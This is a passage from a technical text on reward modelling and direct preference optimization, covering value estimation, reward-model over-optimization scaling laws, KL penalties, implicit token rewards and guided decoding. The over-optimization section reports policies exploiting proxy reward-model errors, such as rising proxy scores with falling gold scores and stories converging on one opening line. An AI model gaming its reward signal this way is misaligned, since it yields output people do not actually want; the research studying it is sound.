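A reward model makes Monte Carlo estimation possible again, because it can score each completion in a single pass. The procedure is unchanged, except that $\hat V(s)$ now averages the model's scores in place of true ones. The average is an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x,y)\mid s]$, the expected score that the reward model will give to the policy's completions. It is not an estimate of human approval. If $r$ is the score that would reflect people's considered preferences, the error has two parts:

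$$\hat V(s) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r \mid s] = \underbrace{\hat V(s) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r \mid s]}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - r \mid s]}_{\text{reward model error}}$$

Increasing the number of rollouts $K$ reduces the noise in the estimate but not the reward model's bias. Suppose the scores of completions from $s$ have a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model overrates these completions by 0.3 on average. With nine rollouts, the noise is about 0.33, similar in size to the bias. With 10,000 rollouts, the noise falls to 0.01, but the estimate is still about 0.3 too high.

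To predict how often people would prefer texts from one prefix over texts from another, one should convert each score gap into a probability before averaging. Suppose the first prefix always leads to a score of 1, and the second leads to 3 or −3 with equal probability, for a value of 0. A text from the first prefix has a 12% chance of being preferred to a text that scores 3 and a 98% chance against one that scores −3, or 55% overall. Converting the value gap of 1 directly would give 73%, which is wrong even with a perfect reward model.

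### Over-optimization

Training favours texts that the reward model overrates, so its errors matter more during optimization than when it scores ordinary texts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with a simple case in which the model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each gain of 1 in the model's score then brings an average gain in true quality of

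$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality would keep rising as the score rose. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality rose and then fell.

Measuring such a curve with human raters would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and measured the gold score. They optimized using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

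They measured how far the new policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial one $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, they used the formula $D = \log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(c_1 - c_2 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \log d)$$

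The constants differ between the two methods. Roughly, $c_1$ describes the early gain and $c_2$ describes the damage from optimizing too far. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = c_1/(2c_2)$. For example, if $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $D = 6.25$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among more answers would lower the gold score even though the proxy score would keep rising.

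Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies reached higher peaks. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more. The main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the experiments leave out any difference between the labels and what people really want.

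One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's texts and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the constants stay the same and distances add, covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds instead of one adds $c_2\, d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four would then add only as much as going from one to two. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues similarly found that retraining slowed over-optimization but each further round helped less.

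Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of the number of comparisons, $M$, more precisely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The first two fits are too close to settle the exact form. Growth remained slow when label noise reversed about a third of the choices. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy or use human labels.

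In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on story rankings from Reddit votes. In one run, the policy's rating under this gold standard rose to 803 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, then fell to 501 by the end of training.

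Accuracy on existing stories poorly predicted which reward model would train the best policy. Reward models that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold standard more often than those that answered directly, but the direct models produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. In a separate test, a reward model with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

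The gold-standard ratings in this study may also have been misleading. In one setting with a direct reward model, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point had the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from policies trained with direct reward models in only 42 of 80 cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final policy with new human judgements and adversarial prompts, since a high reward-model score is not enough.

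### The penalty for drifting from the reference model

The usual safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit. The log-probability of a text is the sum over its tokens, so the penalty splits into one charge per token:

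$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases}\hat r(x,y) & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times \log 3 = 0.11$. If the policy gives 0.3 and the reference model gives 0.6, the penalty is $-0.07$, which adds to the reward. The penalty on a single token can therefore be negative, but the average over texts the policy generates is never negative.

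The penalty is largest when the policy often writes text that the reference model almost never would. A token with a probability of 0.5 under the policy and one in a million under the reference model receives a penalty of 1.3. The penalty discourages the failures Lambert describes, such as repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. It also keeps the policy's output closer to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

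The penalty protects much less against errors on ordinary text. In the earlier example, a biased judge scored step B at 0.96 and step A at 0.9, although B led to far fewer acceptable texts. The reference model already chose B 60% of the time, so choosing it more often adds little to the penalty. If only this choice can change, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ chooses B 73% of the time, and the share of acceptable texts falls from 48% to 39%. At $\beta = 0.01$, it chooses B almost always, and the share falls to 20%.

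The evidence that the penalty improves the final policy is mixed. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance from the reference model. But Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. In their experiments the penalty had an effect like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, where $\beta$ has the same role, the weakest penalty gave the best result. The gold rating peaked at 1,122 with $\beta = 0.002$ and at 357 with $\beta = 0.1$. Those runs were short, so the stronger penalties may have kept the policy from learning much.

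How much drift is safe also depends on how much data the reward model had. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(D, \log M)}$$

so the allowed divergence $D$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify an increase in $D$ of about 2.3.

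## Reading rewards and values from a preference-tuned model

An explicit reward model scores only finished texts, so estimating a prefix's value with one still takes rollouts or a critic. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The tuned model's probabilities then define a reward for every finished text. If training has gone well enough, they also give the change in a kind of value from one token to the next.

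### The best policy under the penalty

DPO has the same goal as the penalized training described above, a high reward with little drift from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin by working out which policy is best for this goal. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

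Combining the two expectations and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it generally doesn't add up to 1 over all texts. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

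In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value of reward minus penalty that any policy can reach.

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. At $\beta = 1$, a text that scores 1 becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to one that scores 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Nobody can compute this policy directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

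$$r(x,y) = \beta\log u(y) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $u(y)$ is how many times as likely a text is under the best policy as under the reference model.

### How the normalizing term cancels

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the term drops out when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt:

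$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{u(y_1)}{u(y_2)}\right)$$

DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

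This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the model's score. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model degenerated.

DPO training uses only the policy and the reference model, and generates no text. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons.

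If training reaches the best policy, the implicit reward equals the true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio form doesn't limit which Bradley–Terry preferences a policy can express, as long as the reference model gives every text some probability and the policy can be any distribution. However, the form fixes the offset for each prompt. Suppose every answer to one prompt scores 1 and every answer to another scores 0. The best policy matches the reference model on both prompts, so all the implicit rewards are zero. An implicit reward therefore compares an answer with what was achievable on that prompt, and doesn't show whether the answer is good in absolute terms.

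### From whole texts to single tokens

DPO's original derivation treats a whole answer as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends it to individual tokens. The soft value $V^*(s)$ of a prefix is the highest expected total of reward minus penalty that any policy can get from there on. It equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ at the prompt and zero after the end of the text.

Choosing the next token is the same problem as before, with tokens in place of texts. Token $a$ brings any immediate reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to a prefix $s'$ with soft value $V^*(s')$. The best policy is therefore

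$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $V^*(s)$ has the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)+V^*(s')}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm of the first equation gives the main result:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

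A token's log-ratio multiplied by β equals the token's own reward plus the change in soft value. This sum has the same form as an ordinary advantage, so Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) call it the optimal advantage in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*.

When the only reward comes at the end, adding up the log-ratios over an unfinished text cancels all the soft values in between:

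$$\beta\sum_{i<t}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)} = V^*(s_t) - V^*(x)$$

The sum over a prefix therefore estimates how much the soft value has risen since the prompt. Computing it requires no rollouts or critic, only one pass over the text with the tuned model and one with the reference model to get the log-ratio at every token. Because the sum measures only the rise from the prompt, we can use it to compare drafts written for the same prompt but not for different prompts.

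Applying the formula for $V^*$ repeatedly, from the end of the text back to $s$, shows how to compute a soft value from rollouts of the reference model:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\mid s\right]$$

For this reason, the original DPO paper calls $\beta\log Z(x)$ the soft value of the reference policy. This is the same number as the value the best penalized policy can achieve, although it is computed from an average over the reference model's texts.

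### Soft and ordinary values in the running example

Suppose the reference model is the policy from the running example, which picks step A 40% of the time and passes 90% of the time after A and 20% after B. At $\beta = 1$, the soft values are

$$V^*(A) = \log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93$$

$$V^*(B) = \log(0.2e + 0.8) = 0.30$$

$$V^*(x) = \log(0.48e + 0.52) = 0.60$$

The best penalized policy picks A with probability $0.4\,e^{0.33} = 0.56$ and B with probability 0.44. The log-ratios, which equal the changes in soft value, are $\log(0.56/0.4) = +0.33$ for A and $\log(0.44/0.6) = -0.31$ for B. If a text passes after A, its remaining log-ratios sum to 1 − 0.93 = +0.07, so its implicit reward is 0.33 + 0.07 = +0.40. If it fails after A, they sum to −0.93, so its implicit reward is 0.33 − 0.93 = −0.60.

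The ordinary advantages were +0.42 and −0.28. The soft advantages differ because they describe a policy that can still improve after the choice. After B, the best penalized policy raises the pass rate from the reference model's 20% to 40.5% and incurs a penalty of 0.109, which leaves a soft value of 0.30.

This extra value is larger where the outcome is more uncertain, because there is more to gain from shifting probability toward good endings. For large β it is approximately

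$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{ref}}(s) \approx \frac{\text{Var}_{\text{ref}}(R\mid s)}{2\beta}$$

In the example, the exact gains are 0.121 at the prompt, 0.095 after B and only 0.035 after A, where most texts already pass. The gain at the prompt is larger than the gain after either step, so both signals are lower than the ordinary advantages, A's by about 0.09 and B's by about 0.03.

Soft values also differ from the ordinary values of the tuned model itself, because those leave out the penalty:

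| Type of value | Prompt | After A | After B | Change for A | Change for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, reference model | 0.480 | 0.900 | 0.200 | +0.420 | −0.280 |
| Soft, $\beta=1$ | 0.601 | 0.935 | 0.295 | +0.333 | −0.306 |
| Ordinary, best penalized policy | 0.715 | 0.961 | 0.405 | +0.246 | −0.310 |

The log-ratios are therefore the wrong advantages to use when training a different policy, even if DPO has worked perfectly.

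### What β does to the signal

The soft value moves between two limits as β changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that it approaches the reference model's average score as β grows, and the best reachable score as β shrinks. In the example:

| β | Prompt | After A | After B | Probability of A | Change for A | Change for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
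| Very large | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.42 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.42 | +0.41 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.56 | +0.33 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.75 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, step B has a soft value of 0.84 although four out of five reference texts fail after it. The penalty is so low that a policy can steer almost every text to a passing ending and still keep most of the reward. The choice between A and B then makes little difference, so the signals shrink.

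With pass/fail scores, these two limits correspond to the soft and hard labels from *Math-Shepherd*. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the two could be more accurate than either, since averages are too low when the model is weak and maximums are too high. Whether this is true depends on what the value is for, because the average is already the right estimate of how the reference model will do from a prefix.

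With pass/fail scores, the soft value always rises with the reference model's pass rate, so $\beta$ changes the size of the signals without changing which prefix ranks higher. With graded scores, $\beta$ can change the ranking. Suppose one prefix always leads to a score of 0.6, and another leads to a score of 1 in 30% of texts and 0 in the rest. The first has the higher ordinary value (0.6 against 0.3), but at $\beta = 0.1$ the second has the higher soft value (0.88 against 0.6).

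A low β also makes soft values hard to check with rollouts. If a tester runs eight reference rollouts from B, there is a 17% chance that all of them fail, and the estimated soft value is then 0. If exactly one passes, the estimate is 0.79, while the true value is 0.84. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default β and 0.5 for summaries, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.05, but the effect of a given β depends on how widely the rewards are spread.

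### What holds for any two models

One part of the theory needs no assumptions about training. Yuan and colleagues prove that, for any two language models and any β,

$$\beta\sum_{i<t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\mid s_t\right]$$

The right-hand side is a soft value, computed with the model's own implicit reward. The equation holds because the exponential is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a finished text, and averaging that ratio over the reference model's completions gives the ratio for the prefix. This proof doesn't depend on the loss function, so a developer could train the implicit reward on pass/fail labels instead of comparisons.

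The equation always holds, even for a model trained on randomly labelled comparisons, so it is no evidence that the values are useful. The log-ratios always give correct soft values for *some* reward, but how close that reward is to what people want is an open question.

The log-ratios are also safer to use than logits, the raw outputs from which a language model computes its probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits at a prefix doesn't change the probabilities. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that for models fine-tuned on example texts, the logits match the action values of the implicit reward only up to an unknown constant for each prefix. To read values from the logits, they have to assume that this constant usually varies less between prefixes than the values do. Using log-ratios doesn't require this assumption, because the constant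 disappears when the model turns logits into probabilities.

### Whether training reaches the best policy

The derivation of $\pi^*$ allows the policy to be any probability distribution. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows, using only the chain rule of probability, that in this setting a score for every whole text corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities. A real network has to approximate those probabilities from the prefix alone, even though the right probability for the next token depends on the scores of all possible continuations.

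Blondel and colleagues show that if no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$ and texts have at most $T$ tokens, the KL divergence from the best policy is at most $2T\varepsilon$. With 500 tokens and logit errors of at most 0.01, the bound is 10, about the KL divergence produced by picking the best of 60,000 answers. The actual divergence may be far smaller, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The experiments that confirmed the correspondence used tiny models with small vocabularies.

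A limited network can also rank answers wrongly, which is worse than being imprecise. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model picks each with equal probability. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The third answer has the lowest reward, but its probability always lies between the other two, so no value of $\theta$ ranks the answers correctly.

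DPO then can't fit every comparison exactly, and the policy it learns depends on how often each pair is compared. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit those. At $\beta = 1$, the probabilities end up near 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best answer becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A separate reward model could fit all three rewards, and training the same policy on it would lower $\theta$ and raise the average reward.

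A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but there are vastly more possible texts, so it can't represent every reward either. The example doesn't show how large the errors are in practice. Models trained with Gopalan and colleagues' modified loss, which adds variables to account for the mismatch, predicted held-out human preferences better than models trained with DPO, so the mismatch probably does some harm in practice.

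### Comparisons that leave the reward open

DPO inherits the weaknesses of the Bradley–Terry model. If raters favour long answers out of habit, so does the implicit reward. Another problem arises on pairs where every label agrees, including the many pairs with only one label. On these pairs, the loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward widens, and DPO can widen it without limit by pushing the rejected answer's probability toward zero. A higher β doesn't prevent this, because it only changes how much the probabilities must move to produce a given gap. With an explicit reward model, the KL penalty still applies when the policy is later trained, so a large but finite reward gap shifts the policy by a finite amount.

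The loss also depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so lowering both by 3 leaves it unchanged. In practice, both often fall, and Rafailov and colleagues explain why in their 2024 paper. Averaged over texts from the reference model, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, in which case those answers should become less likely on average. A negative implicit reward therefore does not mean that a text is bad. In the running example, the average reference text has an implicit reward of −0.12.

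When the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, it has to go to other texts, which the comparisons may not cover. Researchers call this a problem of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the texts that matter. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no mechanism for making a good answer more likely if nothing like it appears in the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem by which methods that learn from a fixed dataset, such as DPO, need coverage of all possible responses to be sure of finding the best policy, while reinforcement learning on newly sampled texts needs only partial coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound, dependent on coverage, on the error of any method that learns from a fixed dataset. These are worst-case results, and a network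 may generalize well to texts outside its data. But a log-ratio for an unfamiliar draft relies on that generalization, and a reader can't tell this from the number alone.

### Why the split among tokens can stay undetermined

Comparisons concern whole texts, so the DPO loss depends only on the sum of a text's log-ratios. A value for a prefix needs part of that sum. Suppose the data contain a single comparison from the running example, in which a text that goes through A and passes beats one that goes through B and fails. The best penalized policy would give the two texts the following log-ratios at $\beta = 1$. A second model, which still picks A 40% of the time, gets the same totals by changing only the endings:

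| Part of the text | Best penalized policy | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step A | +0.33 | 0 |
| Ending after A (passes) | +0.07 | +0.40 |
| Total | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Step B | −0.31 | 0 |
| Ending after B (fails) | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Total | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The two models have identical loss, but the soft value rises by 0.33 at step A under the first model and doesn't change under the second.

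Enough data would rule out the second model. If it gave every passing text through A a total of +0.40 and every failing one −0.60, with step A still at zero, the probabilities of all endings after A would add up to

$$0.9\,e^{0.40} + 0.1\,e^{-0.60} = 1.40$$

This is impossible. The log-ratio of A has to account for the excess, and $\log 1.40$ is about 0.33, the correct figure. So the totals for all texts determine the split, but real datasets contain only a few texts per prompt. If both answers in a pair begin with the same tokens, the log-ratios of those tokens cancel, and the comparison gives no direct information about them. If every answer in a dataset goes through A, the log-ratio of A depends entirely on how the network generalizes.

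Perfect data would still not reveal when a reward was earned. Take any number $\Phi(s)$ for each prefix, with $\Phi = 0$ at the end of a text, and change the token rewards to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The total reward for each text changes only by $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for all answers to the prompt, so the comparisons stay the same. The soft values change by $-\Phi(s)$, which offsets the change in rewards, so the log-ratios stay the same too. For example, if we added a reward of 0.5 for step A immediately and subtracted it at the end, the log-ratio of A would still be +0.33. This ambiguity is harmless if the reward comes only at the end, but we can't tell from a high log-ratio whether a token was good in itself or only made a good ending more likely.

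Trained models differ in how they divide the total reward among tokens. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. A DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters identified the incorrect tokens and left the rewards for the other tokens mostly unchanged. This is encouraging, but it is one hand-picked example. In an example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave nearly the same reward to every token and identified only some of the errors.

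Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, cite earlier work in which punctuation and line breaks got large implicit rewards. They suggest that this reflects an early stage of training, because in their own DPO run the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit rewards became more stable over time. The ranking changed a lot in a separate run of their method, which learns a weight for each token from these rewards. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. However, they measured stability by comparing each checkpoint with the final one, so the similarity would reach 100% at the end even if the final ranking were wrong.

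## Using implicit values in decoding and training

Steering a model while it writes requires a value for each partial text it might continue, which a critic left over from PPO can supply. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2023) used such a critic to guide a tree search, which raised a chatbot's win rate with human judges by 5 percentage points over ordinary sampling from the same policy. Most developers don't save or publish their critics, but many publish a preference-tuned model along with the model it started from, and the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities can replace the critic.

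### Adjusting the next-token probabilities

The most direct method changes the probability of every possible next token:

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(y_t\mid s_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid s_t)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model to steer, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the tuned and untuned copies of a second model, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. The sign $\propto$ means the results must still be rescaled to sum to 1.

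Suppose steps A and B from the running example are single tokens, and a base model picks A 30% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the best penalized policy made A 1.40 times as likely as the reference model did, and B 0.74 times as likely. The base model's probability of A rises to 45% with $\gamma = 1$ and to 61% with $\gamma = 2$.

If the base model is also the reference model, $\gamma = 1$ gives back the tuned model. For whole texts, a higher $\gamma$ is equivalent to dividing β by $\gamma$. For single tokens this is only approximate, because the log-ratios contain soft values computed at the old β. In the running example, $\gamma = 10$ makes the reference model pick A more than 99% of the time, but the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ picks it only 75%. Strong guidance can therefore move a model further from its original behaviour than the reward justifies.

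Each new token requires a pass through three models instead of one. Two 7-billion-parameter guides add about a fifth to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter base model, but they triple the computation of a 7-billion-parameter one. All three models must share a vocabulary, since the formula combines their probabilities for the same token. The method also needs the base model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

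### Ranking chunks of text

A beam search avoids both restrictions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, let a large model write short chunks of text and used two small models to choose among them:

1. Start with $W$ copies of the prompt.
2. Sample $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens for each partial text, using the unmodified base model.
3. Score each of the $WK$ results, $y'$, by its summed log-ratio from the start of the answer:

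$$S(y') = \sum_{i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_i\mid s_i)}$$

4. Keep the $W$ results with the highest scores and return to step 2 until they are finished. Then output the best one.

This ranks the candidates by their estimated soft value, because they all have the same prompt.

With $W = 1$ and chunks long enough to hold a whole answer, the method is best-of-$K$ sampling. Shorter chunks let it drop a bad answer early. The small models can have a different vocabulary from the base model, because a program can convert each chunk to text and retokenize it for them. The base model only has to return text.

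Zhou and colleagues tested the search on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. They used the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Guidance from Zephyr, a public 7-billion-parameter model, and its untuned version raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%. It also raised the win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which was available only through a commercial service, from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models themselves won only about 10% of comparisons, so a model that writes worse answers can apparently still help to choose between better ones.

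The base model generates every candidate, so the output stays fairly close to its usual text. A larger $WK$ or a smaller $L$ steers the output more strongly, which Zhou and colleagues warn can lead to over-optimization.

The search also depends on how the tuned model divides its reward among tokens. If the model put all the reward on the endings, steps A and B would both score zero and the search couldn't drop B early, even if the model scored finished texts correctly. Before relying on a pair of guides, a developer can check whether their scores halfway through an answer predict their scores at the end.

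### Log-ratios compared with trained scorers

The alternative to a log-ratio is a prefix scorer, a critic trained by Monte Carlo regression on a fixed set of scored texts. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for adjusting single tokens and for ranking chunks. In early tests with small GPT-2 models, log-ratios worked better for adjusting tokens and prefix scorers worked better for ranking chunks, so the paper's method, Integrated Value Guidance (IVG), uses each for the task it did better.

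The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0. The log-ratios came from Tulu 2, a public 7-billion-parameter model, and its version before DPO. The searches kept two partial texts and tried two 30-token continuations of each.

| Guidance | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 25.6 |
| Log-ratio on tokens | 10.1 | 16.1 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
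| Log-ratio on chunks | 12.0 | 18.6 | 22.8 | 28.6 |
| Trained scorer on chunks | 13.8 | 19.3 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| IVG | 16.5 | 20.7 | 26.5 | 33.8 |

Adjusting tokens with log-ratios had almost no effect by itself. It beat trained scorers at the token level mainly because they performed so badly. When a trained scorer adjusted Mistral's tokens, the average score from a separate reward model fell from −5.7 to −11.1.

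Most of IVG's improvement came from the trained scorer's ranking of chunks. That scorer had an advantage in this table because it learned from one of the strongest public reward models of the time. In a second set of runs, where both guides used Llama-2 7B and the same preference data, the trained scorer still ranked chunks better, by 1.0 to 4.0 points. Across both sets, adding the token-level log-ratios improved on the trained scorer alone in only five of eight cases.

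Chunk ranking was also faster than the token-level method. It added little to the running time of the 70-billion-parameter model, while the token-level method had to run both guides for every token before the base model could continue. Liu and colleagues suggest that chunk ranking alone may be more efficient in practice, but it takes more computation in total. The base model writes four tokens for every one in the final answer, so with two 7-billion-parameter guides, chunk ranking takes about 4.8 times the arithmetic of ordinary decoding, compared with 1.2 times for the token-level method. Chunk ranking saves time only if the hardware has the capacity to process the four candidates in parallel.

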